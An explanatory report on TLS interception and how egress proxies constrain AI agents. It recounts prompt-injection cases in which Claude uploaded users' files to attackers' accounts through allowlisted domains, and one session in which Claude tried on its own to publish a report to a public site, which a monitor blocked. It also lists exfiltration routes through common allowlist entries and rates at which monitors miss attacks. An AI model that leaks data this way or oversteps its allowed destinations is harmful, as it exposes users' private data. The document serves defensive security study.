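# What TLS interception and data loss prevention teach about mediating AI agent network traffic

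## What can a proxy see and control in an agent's encrypted traffic?

Organisations use TLS interception and data loss prevention (DLP) to watch and restrict what leaves their networks. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts web traffic and lets a client, such as a browser, check which server it is talking to. An organisation that intercepts TLS ends the client's encrypted connection at its own proxy, reads the content there, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. DLP products inspect outgoing content and block or report whatever looks like sensitive data. Both technologies are older than AI agents, but developers now put similar proxies between an agent and the internet, because an agent may have both private files and a network connection, and someone may trick it into sending the files out.

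### Agents and the traffic they produce

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes the usual loop of a software-engineering agent. Once the model receives a task, it reasons about the next step, calls one or more tools and reads their output, repeating this cycle until it completes the task or runs out of budget. The tools often include a shell, so the agent can read and write files, run code and send network requests with whatever privileges its environment gives it.

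Prompt injection is possible because the user's instructions and the material the agent works on reach the model as one body of text. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Joos and Pradel call an injection direct when it arrives in the task description and indirect when it arrives in a tool's output, such as a fetched web page. They also tested malicious tools and planted scripts. Of their 340 attacks, 99.41% took effect on an agent that ran without supervision.

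Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a controlled exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher persuaded an employee to launch Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prepared prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because every run used the same prompt, the result doesn't show how often injections succeed in general. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic puts the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions can miss an attack like the one in the exercise because the instructions come from the user. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can stop such a leak, through limits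 on which files the agent can reach and where it can send data.

Egress mediation forces all outbound traffic through a component that allows, changes or refuses each connection or request. It can limit where data goes only if programs can't bypass that component. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's optional sandbox runs shell commands on Linux in a network namespace (an isolated copy of the system's networking) with no outside connection, so a program that ignores the proxy can't reach the outside network. Joos and Pradel get much the same effect by refusing every connection except those to the proxy and those within the agent's own environment.

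The proxy usually enforces an allowlist, letting the agent contact the domains on the list and refusing all others. Claude Code's list starts empty, and by default the user decides whether to allow a new domain when a command first needs it. *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding agent, describes a stricter default in which an empty list blocks all requests. For the cloud version of the same agent, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a choice between full internet access and a list of allowed domains.

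Many domains on such a list belong to services shared by many customers, each with a separate account or organisation called a tenant. Two companies that store files with the same provider may connect to the same domain, and the credential in each request determines whose storage the request opens. Tenant binding is a rule that a request to an allowed service succeeds only if it authenticates as an approved tenant. A proxy can enforce this rule by checking the credential, or it can add a header listing the tenants the service should admit. It has to decrypt the request to do either.

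### How a client checks a server

A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The client first sends a ClientHello message, which normally includes the server's name, unencrypted. The server replies with its half of a key exchange and with a certificate, a signed document that ties a domain name to a public key.

*A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot, 2020) lists, in order, the checks the client then makes. The client follows the signatures from the server's certificate, through any intermediate certificates, to a root certificate it already trusts. Operating systems and browsers come with a list of these roots. The client also checks that the server's certificate matches the domain it asked for, and that every certificate in the chain is in date and unrevoked. Some browsers also require proof that the certificate appears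 in public logs. Some clients accept only particular keys for a given site, a practice called pinning.

A certificate is public, so presenting one doesn't prove a server's identity. The current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, therefore also requires the server to sign the handshake with the private key that matches its certificate. After the handshake, only the two endpoints can read the data, and nobody can alter it undetected. These properties should hold even against an attacker who completely controls the network. The length of the data stays visible, though the endpoints can pad their messages to obscure it.

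A proxy that merely sits on the path is in the same position as that attacker. It can copy the server's certificate, but it cannot sign with the server's key. Interception gets around this by changing what the client trusts.

### Interception, step by step

1. An administrator installs the proxy's own root certificate in the client's list of trusted roots. As Bursztein, in *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*, explains, any root on that list can vouch for any website, so one installation covers the whole web.

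2. Something steers the client's connection to the proxy. Antivirus software on the same computer alters the operating system's network stack to do this, while an office network may use firewall rules. An agent's sandbox can do it by offering no other route.

3. The proxy answers the ClientHello as though it were the requested server. It makes a certificate for that server's name on the fly, signs it with its own root, and presents it. The client's checks succeed, because the chain of signatures ends at a root on its list.

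4. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real server. Here the proxy is the client, and checking the real certificate is now its job.

5. The client sends its request, encrypted with keys that it shares with the proxy. The proxy decrypts it, and for a moment the request is plain text. The proxy can read it, change it or refuse it before encrypting it again for the server. The response comes back the same way.

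The proxy therefore maintains two separate connections and handles plain text between them. Rescorla requires it to behave as a proper TLS server on one side and a proper TLS client on the other, including verifying the original server's certificate. He also notes that the protocol's security analysis applies only to each connection separately, so it doesn't cover what happens to the plain text in between. Because the client never sees the server's real certificate, it can no longer check for revocation or pin a key, and it depends on the proxy to be as careful as it would have been. Many products have not been, according to Bursztein. The proxy's signing key also becomes worth stealing. In an advisory excerpted in Schneier on Security's *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (2019), the US National Security Agency identifies the primary risk as abuse of the proxy's certificate authority to issue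 unauthorised certificates that clients will trust.

Splitting TLS connections with an installed root certificate does not work everywhere. Some programs and devices keep their own list of roots and make it hard to add one. Some servers also require a certificate from the client, so the proxy has to authenticate on the client's behalf. Some interceptors have tried to avoid installing a root by using certificates from publicly trusted authorities, but browser and operating-system makers sanctioned the issuers when they found out. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot conclude that splitting connections makes sense only on home and enterprise networks, where someone controls the machines. An agent's sandbox should be one of the easier cases, since its operator usually decides what is installed in it.

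### Why organisations intercept at all

Much of network security was developed when web traffic was readable, but most of that traffic is now encrypted with TLS. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot count 19 uses for plain text that still lack a substitute, including blocking malware downloads, detecting intrusions, keeping records for compliance, troubleshooting, parental control and DLP. Without interception, a DLP product on the network has only metadata, such as the domain, the traffic pattern and the amount of data sent, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a file is confidential.

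An industry draft argued that TLS 1.3 would interfere with security standards for payment cards and critical infrastructure, but the two researchers looked for the requirements in question and could not find them. They also ask whether some uses really need interception or whether it is just the easiest way to keep an old practice going. For several uses, including DLP, they list endpoint monitoring as an alternative.

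The analysis of incentives matters more for agents. None of the 19 cases gives both the client's side and the server's side a strong reason to help. A company wants to stop leaks from its own network, but the service at the other end has little interest in how it does so. Interception needs only one end to cooperate, which is probably a large part of its appeal.

### What each control has to go on

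Suppose an agent uses its operator's account to upload a finished sales report to files.example.com, a storage service the operator has approved. Every control should allow this legitimate upload, but their decisions would be based on very different amounts of information.

A basic firewall allows or blocks a connection based on its address and port. Joos and Pradel ran into the limits of this approach when they built a system that checks an agent's calls to the operating system. At that level, installing a package from a public registry and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to an address on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.

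A domain filter decides based on the server's name. Claude Code's built-in proxy, for example, by default checks the hostname a program requests against the allowlist and passes the encrypted stream along without decrypting it. Other filters read the name from the ClientHello, and they may lose access to it. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, defines a TLS extension that encrypts the name, so that an observer can tell which provider a client is contacting but not which of the provider's sites. It mentions that a managed network can respond by disabling the extension through policy or by intercepting the traffic. A proxy that the client must ask for each host by name is less exposed to this change, because it receives the name in the connection request.

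An intercepting proxy decides on the request itself. That includes the method (the type of action, such as fetching or sending), the path (which resource on the server), the headers, the credential and the body. For the sales report, the difference looks like this:

| | Firewall | Domain filter | Intercepting proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server name | No | files.example.com | files.example.com |
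| Amount of data | Roughly | Roughly | Exactly |
| Action | No | No | Upload of a new file to a given folder |
| Account | No | No | The credential sent with the request |
| Content | No | No | The sales report |

If the agent made the same upload with a key to someone else's account, neither the firewall nor the domain filter would detect the difference.

Access to the plain text also gives the operator finer control. OpenAI's coding agent has a limited mode which, according to *Codex CLI MITM Hooks*, permits only three HTTP methods, all normally used to request information from a server rather than send it data. The method is encrypted with the rest of the request, so the proxy must terminate TLS to apply this rule. Credential injection, in which the operator keeps the real key outside the agent's environment and the proxy adds it to approved requests, also requires TLS termination. In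 Claude Code's version, which depends on an experimental TLS setting, the agent's commands get a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key in requests to hosts the operator has chosen. If the proxy does not terminate TLS, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but the real key is not exposed.

Even an intercepting proxy can read only the protocols it understands. In Joos and Pradel's system, a raw connection that is not web traffic appears only as a host and a port. When the proxy can read a request's body, it may still fail to recognise data that someone has disguised, which is a standing problem for DLP. A credential is only a string of characters, so the proxy can detect that a request carries a key but cannot tell whose key it is without something to compare it with, such as the one key that the operator issued for that agent.

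## Why can data leave through a domain that is on the allowlist?

A domain filter cannot detect whose account a request uses. Researchers exploited this in January 2026 to get files out of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that Anthropic had released two days earlier. Anthropic's own write-up of the case, published in May, explains what each of the product's defences did while the files were being sent out.

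### The Cowork case

Cowork runs on the user's computer and works in a folder the user chooses. Anthropic expected that few Cowork users could judge whether a shell command was safe, so it wanted limits that didn't depend on anyone's approval. It put the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The agent could reach only two folders on the real computer, the one the user chose and one with Claude's settings. The user's stored credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine because any failure at startup made the whole product unusable. The agent's code still runs inside, under the same limits on files and network.

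That code could contact only the domains on an allowlist. One of them was api.anthropic.com, where programs send requests to Claude, and Cowork could not function without it. The domain also hosts the Files API, which stores each uploaded file in the account whose API key is sent with it.

In the attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key belonging to the attacker. Claude read the file, followed the instructions, and used the attacker's key to upload other files from the folder. The egress proxy let the request through because its destination, api.anthropic.com, was on the allowlist. The files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

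The sandbox worked as Anthropic had designed it. Claude stayed inside the virtual machine, read only the folder the user had opened to it, and contacted only domains on the allowlist. But that folder held the files worth stealing, and Claude had to read them to be useful. Keeping the user's credentials out of reach didn't help, since the attacker supplied another valid one. Credential injection alone has the same limit, because it protects the operator's key but doesn't stop a program from sending a different one.

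The upload would not have looked unusual to Anthropic, which says its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other client. The request also carried a working key. Anthropic also warns that when a malicious tool result steers an agent into leaking data, the log records only a successful, authorised call.

Anthropic says that its custom allowlist proxy failed, while the mature components around it, such as the virtual machine software, held up. The proxy enforced its rule correctly, but the rule covered only the request's destination. Anthropic has since added a proxy that also checks whether the request carries the session's own credential.

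### How the flaw came to light

The route through the Files API was publicly known before Cowork existed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack on Claude's code interpreter, which lets the chat product run code. Anthropic had recently given the interpreter network access, with a default setting called "Package managers only". That setting allowed a short list of domains, and the first was Anthropic's own API.

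Rehberger got Claude to save the user's most recent conversation to a file and upload it to Rehberger's own account. According to its documentation, the service accepted files of up to 30 MB, and an attacker could upload several. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then began to refuse, apparently because the planted text contained a visible API key. Rehberger eventually found a version that worked.

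Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that the default network setting was a security vulnerability because an adversary could use it to take private data. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such reports are in scope and said it should not have closed this one. To fix the problem, Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

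The Cowork disclosure followed on 14 January 2026, when the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. It demonstrated the attack on a folder of confidential property documents. The user added a document that looked like a reusable set of instructions for Claude but contained malicious instructions in text too small and pale to notice. Claude then uploaded a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers, and Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, but in a separate test the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route. PromptArmor says that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but had not fixed it. Anthropic's May account credits the Cowork disclosure only to an unnamed third party, but the details match PromptArmor's report.

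*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that the attack depends on using the attacker's own key at a permitted domain. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that by 16 January Anthropic had confirmed that it would change Cowork's virtual machine and how it interacts with the API.

Two months later, the same route turned up in the chat product. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes hidden instructions delivered through a link that opened Claude with a prompt already filled in. The attack sought to send out the user's conversation history through the Files API, using an attacker's key. The post, dated 18 March and last revised on 27 May, says Anthropic had fixed the prompt injection and was still working on the remaining issues.

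The data left the same way in each of these cases, even though the instructions reached Claude differently. If a vendor fixes only one injection, an attacker who finds another can still send data out that way.

### An entry permits everything at the domain

After the Cowork case, Anthropic proposed treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Cowork's designers only needed the agent to reach the model at api.anthropic.com, but allowing that domain also let the agent upload files to any Anthropic account.

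Before adding a domain, an operator has to check more than whether the company behind it is trustworthy, since data could leak even through Anthropic's own domain. The operator also has to know what a stranger with an account there could receive. The label "Package managers only" describes why the operator allowed the connections, which is to download software, but the domains on the list also offer other functions. Rehberger suspected that several would permit similar leaks.

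PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) goes through some common choices:

- **The npm registry.** Agents need it to install JavaScript packages. Anyone with a free account can also publish a package there, so an injected agent could publish private data in one.
- **GitHub.** Developers allow it so that agents can fetch code. It also accepts uploads to public repositories, and an attacker can use files hosted there to send the agent further instructions.
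- **Google Docs.** A company may keep its own documents there, but the same domain hosts Google Forms, and the owner of a form receives whatever anyone submits.

The Google example also weakens the case for letting an agent fetch pages but not send anything. A form can accept data as part of an ordinary request for a page, so a rule based on the type of request would miss data sent this way.

PromptArmor recommends asking whether an attacker could supply a key for the service or direct a submission to a place the attacker controls. By its reasoning, data can leave through any service that accepts authenticated writes. Such services make up a large part of the useful web and include most of those a company would want an agent to use. An operator can keep the allowlist short, but is unlikely to limit it to domains that accept no writes.

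This kind of leak can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to a company drive. Auto mode, which uses a second model to review the agent's actions, blocked the attempt. The reviewing model now also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public, private or trusted destination, because an upload that is routine in a team's private repository would be a leak in a public one. A domain filter can't distinguish between the two repositories if they are on the same domain.

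Allowlist entries also tend to permit more than the request that prompted them. In Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, an entry that specifies no port opens every port on that host. A user who approves a new domain can also choose not to be asked again, which keeps it open in future sessions. Approving a domain for one download can therefore allow uploads to it later.

The sandbox documentation names github.com as a domain broad enough to allow exfiltration. It also describes a technique called domain fronting. Because the built-in proxy relies on the hostname a program gives it, the program may be able to name a permitted host and send data to a different one. The documentation advises operators who need stronger guarantees to use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

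### Wildcards let in other people's servers

Cloud providers commonly give each customer's storage or server a name under a shared parent domain. An operator who wants an agent to reach one storage area at Amazon may enter *.amazonaws.com, where the asterisk is a wildcard that matches any name. This also lets the agent reach every other customer's resources under that domain, including any that an attacker sets up. PromptArmor gives similar examples from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where an attacker can rent a virtual machine and choose a name for it that matches a wildcard entry. Because the attacker controls the whole server, they can record whatever the agent sends to it.

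The remedy is to put the resource's exact hostname on the allowlist. The hostname identifies the resource, so an ordinary domain filter can separate the operator's storage from the attacker's without decrypting traffic. But every Anthropic API customer uses the same hostname, api.anthropic.com, and only the credential inside the encrypted request distinguishes them, so a more precise allowlist entry would not have closed the Cowork route.

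An operator may still be tempted to use a wildcard, because otherwise each new storage area a project creates will need its own allowlist entry. Claude Code's sandbox accepts such wildcards, and even a bare asterisk, which matches every domain.

### A leak that a domain filter could have stopped

The weakness was different in the phishing exercise of February 2026, in which Claude Code sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address that had no role in the employee's work. An allowlist limited to the domains the work required would have blocked the connection, however Claude interpreted the instructions.

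Restricting file access would also have helped, because the credentials sat in a known location outside the project, which an operator can usually block without disrupting the task. In Cowork, however, the attacker wanted the files that the user had asked the agent to work on.

Anthropic accurately describes both incidents as cases where data left through a permitted path, but they differ in practice. An operator can block an unknown server with little disruption, but Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API. Domain filtering is therefore still worth having, because it forces an attacker to find a permitted service that will accept the data. PromptArmor's examples suggest that this may not take long if the agent has a typical developer's allowlist.

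### Why not rely on the user?

Claude Code originally asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests. Within weeks of the launch, it could see that users paid less attention as the requests piled up. It then added an optional sandbox that lets many commands run without approval, which cut the number of prompts by 84%.

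Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. According to later figures from Anthropic, by August 2026 users approved 97% of individual actions but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Users evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, and push back when the question seems worth their time.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewing model in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

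The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing the prompts with auto mode. Even so, with a refusal rate of 5% late in a session, approval is far from a dependable barrier.

The Cowork attack would have been harder to spot than the commands in that experiment. If the product had asked for approval, the user would have seen a request from an Anthropic product to Anthropic's own service. Only the key was wrong, and few people could tell their own key from someone else's by looking. At launch, Anthropic advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison, whom PromptArmor quotes with approval, thought it unfair to ask that of people who don't program.

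### Why not rely on the model?

Claude often refuses malicious instructions. In Gray Swan's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, the attack success rate rises from about 0.1% on one attempt to 5–6% after 100. Repetition alone could account for the rise, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each give a nearly 10% chance of at least one success. An attacker can make many attempts with little effort by planting the same document in many places.

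Newer models have improved on some tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a set of 129 browser scenarios. But progress has not been steady. On the benchmark with 100 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 9.6% of cases, up from 6.0% for Opus 4.7, according to figures from Anthropic's documentation cited in cozypet's personal blog post *The model regressed. The harness shipped*. An operator who depends on the model's resistance would have to check it again with every release.

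The best published result for auto mode comes from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic hired. It ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three newer Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But it had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, so we can't infer from this result how the newer models would fare against attacks adapted to them. Another outside group, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's reviewing model missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo built these attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

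Neither layer has much to act on when the instruction comes from the user, as it did in the phishing exercise. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

In August 2026 Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later accepted a reader's point that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the web page. The attack tricked Claude into running a planted file during what looked like ordinary work. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no accessible credentials. Cowork already met that description in January, except that its network restriction did not restrict the account.

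## Does intercepting TLS make connections less secure?

A proxy has to decrypt a request to check which account it uses, and the client then relies on the proxy alone to check the real server's certificate. When researchers tested commercial interception products, most checked certificates less well than the browsers behind them, and some didn't check them at all.

Interception does not have to weaken a connection. If the proxy is as strict with the server as a modern browser would be, the encryption between them stays as strong as before. Even then, *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) points out that the proxy adds another TLS client and another TLS server, and either can have bugs.

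### How a web server can detect interception

*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured interception of HTTPS, which is web traffic carried over TLS, from the server's end. To start a TLS connection, a browser sends a ClientHello message listing the cipher suites (sets of encryption methods) and extensions it supports, and this list differs between browser families. The browser then sends its web request, which includes a User-Agent header giving its name and version.

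A proxy usually forwards the browser's User-Agent header but creates a new ClientHello with its own TLS software. If the header identifies the browser as Chrome but Chrome could not have produced the handshake, something has probably intercepted the connection.

The team recorded 874 handshake fingerprints from the four most popular browsers and wrote rules for what each browser can send. The rules rely mainly on features that a given browser has never supported. None of the four ever supported the Heartbeat extension, for example, so a supposed browser that offers it must be something else. A missing cipher suite doesn't count as evidence, because users can switch suites off.

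They then applied the rules to 7.75 billion handshakes from three places:

- **Mozilla's update server for Firefox**, in February 2016. Only certain versions of Firefox contact this server, so the team could compare handshakes with those versions and didn't need the header. Products had intercepted 4.0% of connections.
- **A group of popular e-commerce sites**, in August and September 2015. An invisible image on the pages recorded each visitor's handshake and headers. The rate was 6.2%.
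- **Cloudflare**, a company that then carried about 5% of web traffic, in May 2016. The rate was 10.9% for users in the United States.

The Cloudflare figure is the least certain of these. The raw rate was 31%, largely because automated programs that scrape pages or try stolen passwords often imitate browsers. To filter these out, the team removed rare fingerprints and hosting companies' networks, then kept only large American networks that serve end users, but it warns that abuse may still inflate the result. Firefox's rate is low because it keeps its own list of trusted root certificates, and some antivirus products don't add theirs to it.

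The team estimated that products intercept 5–10% of HTTPS connections, more than ten times the earlier estimates of 0.2% and 0.4%. Those earlier studies used a different method, comparing the certificate a client receives with the one the server sent. *TLS Proxies* (2014) describes 12.3 million such tests, run through an advertising campaign. Durumeric and colleagues could not fully explain the gap, but they suspect the older method missed many corporate networks and mobile devices.

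The study's detection method misses any proxy that copies the browser's ClientHello closely enough. On 1.6% of the e-commerce connections, a proxy left traces in the headers although the handshake looked normal. A proxy that imitates a browser that well probably also offers good encryption, so the sample may over-represent the worse products.

### How much weaker did the connections become?

To measure the effect on security, the team graded each intercepted handshake and compared it with the grade that the browser named in the header would have earned:

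- **A:** as good as a modern browser.
- **B:** less than ideal, but not open to any known attack.
- **C:** open to a known attack, or willing to use RC4, an old cipher with known weaknesses.
- **F:** severely broken, so that an attacker between the proxy and the server could intercept the connection and decrypt it. A product earned this grade if, for example, it failed to check certificates.

Durumeric and colleagues give two sets of figures for how often interception made connections less secure. In the introduction, the figures are 97% of the intercepted Firefox connections, 32% of the e-commerce ones and 54% of the Cloudflare ones. The results section has lower figures for all three. The researchers don't explain the difference, but the lower figures are probably right, because they match both the paper's breakdown of how grades changed and the slides from the conference talk.

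| | Firefox updates | E-commerce sites | Cloudflare (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of connections intercepted | 4.0% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Of these, less secure (introduction) | 97% | 32% | 54% |
| Of these, less secure (results section) | 65.7% | 26.5% | 45.3% |
| Of these, graded F | 36.8% | 17.7% | 16.0% |
| Of these, more secure | 0.0% | 4.1% | 14.0% |

On either set of figures, interception did far more harm than good. But the totals combine different kinds of products. On the e-commerce sites, antivirus software accounted for 58% of the intercepted connections that the team could attribute, and corporate proxies for 35%. In the Firefox data, 47% matched a TLS library on Android phones, but the team could not tell which app was using it.

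A middlebox, an appliance that sits between an office network and the internet, is the closest match to a proxy that an organisation runs for its agents. Middleboxes did worse than the average. Among e-commerce connections with a middlebox's headers, 62.3% had become less secure and 58.1% earned an F. The team also looked at 25 networks with heavy interception, most of them at financial firms, government agencies and educational institutions. Interception had reduced security on all of them except one bank's.

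### When the proxy was an improvement

Interception made some connections safer, and the grades suggest that these tended to come from browsers with weak security. In the Cloudflare data, when the browser's own security earned an A, interception made the connection worse about 70% of the time. When it earned only a C or an F, interception improved the connection in about a third of cases and worsened it in about a ninth. An outdated browser can benefit when a newer program connects to the server on its behalf.

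However, part of Cloudflare's 14% is due to when the team took the measurements. Browsers still treated RC4 as safe when the team collected the e-commerce data, but Chrome and Firefox had dropped it by the time of the Cloudflare measurements. The team therefore gave a C to older versions of Internet Explorer and Safari that offered RC4, which made it easier for a proxy to improve on the browser's grade.

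Middleboxes also failed to help weak browsers in the e-commerce data. Only 2.4% of the connections behind middleboxes came from browsers rated C, but nearly all of those connections were rated F. Whether a weak client benefits seems to depend entirely on the quality of its proxy.

### What the products did by default

Early in 2016, Durumeric and colleagues also tested the products directly by running current browsers through trial versions of 12 middleboxes and 20 antivirus and parental-control products. The browsers visited a site that checked protocol versions, cipher suites, known attacks and the handling of bad certificates. With default settings, 11 of the 12 middleboxes exposed connections to known attacks, and five had severe flaws. Microsoft's gateway did not validate certificates at all, WebTitan's validated them incorrectly, and Check Point's accepted expired ones. The appliances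 from A10 and Cisco offered export-grade ciphers, which vendors had once deliberately weakened to satisfy American export rules.

Among the products that run on the user's own computer, 18 of the 20 reduced security and ten had severe flaws.

The exception among the middleboxes was Blue Coat's ProxySG, which earned an A. It mirrored the browser's ciphers, offering the server the same ones the browser had offered it. The two antivirus products that earned an A did this too. Mirroring is sensible when the client is a current browser, but it doesn't improve an old client's connection, because the proxy repeats the client's weak list of ciphers.

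Even a product that earned an A was not as safe as a browser. The grades covered only the TLS handshake. Browsers also carry their own lists of revoked certificates and can check that a certificate appears in public logs, but none of the tested products did either.

Some vendors weakened connections through mistakes they made when modifying a TLS library or writing their own, while others shipped libraries that were years out of date. Many appliances could have made safer connections if an administrator had changed the settings, but the settings were hard to understand. Cisco's appliance, for example, let administrators type the permitted ciphers into a text box but didn't list the available ones.

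When the team reported the flaws in August 2016, many vendors didn't reply. Several said that secure configuration was the customer's responsibility and that they would not change the defaults. One would not accept a report without a product serial number. But Fortinet fixed its weakness the next month, and A10 had already added a setup wizard that recommends better ciphers.

### A closer look at certificate checks

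Testers had found similar problems before. According to Waked and colleagues, Jeff Jarmoc ran seven certificate tests on four appliances in 2012, and Will Dormann later found flaws in two more. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* describes a 2015 test in which the journalist Hanno Böck found that all three antivirus suites he examined lowered security. Most of the work on appliances covered only a few kinds of bad certificate.

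Between July 2017 and March 2018, Waked and colleagues tested 17 versions of 13 appliances, from free software to expensive enterprise products, all on their default settings. Each appliance stood between a test browser and a web server that the researchers controlled. The server presented faulty certificates in 32 tests, and the researchers recorded whether the appliance blocked the connection. Firefox had refused all of these certificates when connected directly.

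Four appliances did not validate certificates by default. Anyone able to intercept traffic between one of these appliances and the internet could pose as any website to everyone behind that appliance. Endian's appliance validated certificates after the researchers changed a setting. Comodo's had a similar setting, but it did not turn on validation.

Three other appliances, from Trend Micro, McAfee and CacheGuard, used pre-generated keys. Every copy of each product had the same private key, so anyone who obtained a copy could recover the key and use it to impersonate websites to other customers. A safe design creates a new root certificate and private key for each installation. McAfee's certificate contained a comment advising customers to replace it, but the installation process gave no such warning. CacheGuard's documentation wrongly stated that the product created its certificate during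 installation.

Nine appliances stored their private keys unencrypted, and on seven of those, any program running on the appliance could read the keys. Eleven accepted certificates signed with MD5, which is weak enough that attackers can forge certificates. Only three checked whether a certificate had been revoked.

The appliances did better on some older weaknesses. All 13 were protected against four well-known attacks on TLS, including two that had affected several products in 2016. Four of the appliances offered no weak ciphers.

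### Did vendors fix the flaws?

Some products appear in both studies. Microsoft's gateway did not validate certificates in 2016 but did two years later. By then, Cisco's appliance no longer offered RC4 or export-grade ciphers, and Sophos had also dropped RC4.

Updates to TLS interception products don't always improve security. Waked and colleagues tested six products in 2017, reported the flaws to the vendors, and then tested the latest releases in 2018. Cisco's newer build accepted some expired certificates and dangerously short keys that the older one had blocked. WebTitan fixed one known weakness but began to accept SSL 3.0, an obsolete predecessor of TLS. Untangle's new release behaved exactly like the old one.

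Three of the six companies replied to the 2017 reports. One sent only an automatic message, and another said it had passed the matter to its research team. The third, Netgate, which makes pfSense, said it opposes TLS interception in principle but includes it because customers ask for it. It added that the code comes from Squid, an outside open-source proxy that it doesn't fully control. Most of the tested appliances used Squid.

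The researchers concluded that notifying vendors had little effect. Six products are a small sample, but the Cisco and WebTitan results show that an appliance can fail a test it passed the year before.

### Why nobody notices a failed check

Suppose a browser behind an intercepting proxy asks for files.example.com, and an impostor answers with a self-signed certificate. Without the proxy, the browser would refuse to connect. A proxy that doesn't validate certificates accepts the impostor's and then presents the browser with a new one of its own, as it does for every site. The browser's checks succeed, and it shows the usual lock icon.

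The browser has correctly verified the proxy, which is the only party it is connected to. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, a warning from the US cybersecurity agency, points out that the client may also be unable to see which protocol version and ciphers the proxy negotiated with the real server.

The new certificate also often looks stronger than the one it replaces, so the browser can't detect the original's weaknesses. In Waked and colleagues' tests, four appliances accepted websites with 512-bit keys, which are short enough to break, and presented them to the browser with 2048-bit keys. Cisco's appliance instead copied the short key length into its own certificate, so Firefox blocked the connection. Most appliances also presented a modern version of TLS to the browser even when the server used an old one.

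Pinning doesn't help here. Durumeric and colleagues note that Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped their pinning checks when a certificate led back to a root an administrator had installed. Browser makers did this so that interception in offices would keep working.

The substitution can also mislead someone who is testing the browser. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that sends a browser to test sites with bad certificates to see whether the browser rejects them. Behind an intercepting proxy, the browser may receive a good certificate in place of the bad one, so the tool has to check for a proxy before it can interpret the result.

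Proxies can also be too strict. According to a notice from the firewall maker Check Point, reproduced by BugZero, a date error in two of its software versions took effect on 1 March 2026. Among other problems, HTTPS inspection could not connect to sites whose certificates were less than a day old. Users complain when they can't open a website, but they are unlikely to notice when a proxy accepts a certificate it should have refused, because the page loads normally. This probably helps explain how some of the flaws in these studies stayed in products for so long.

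### What has happened since 2018

Current products may be much better than those of 2018, but nobody appears to have published a comparably broad test since Waked and colleagues' study. The interception rates are even older. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (October 2026), whose design includes an intercepting proxy, still relies on the 2017 study for its estimate that products intercept 4–10% of connections.

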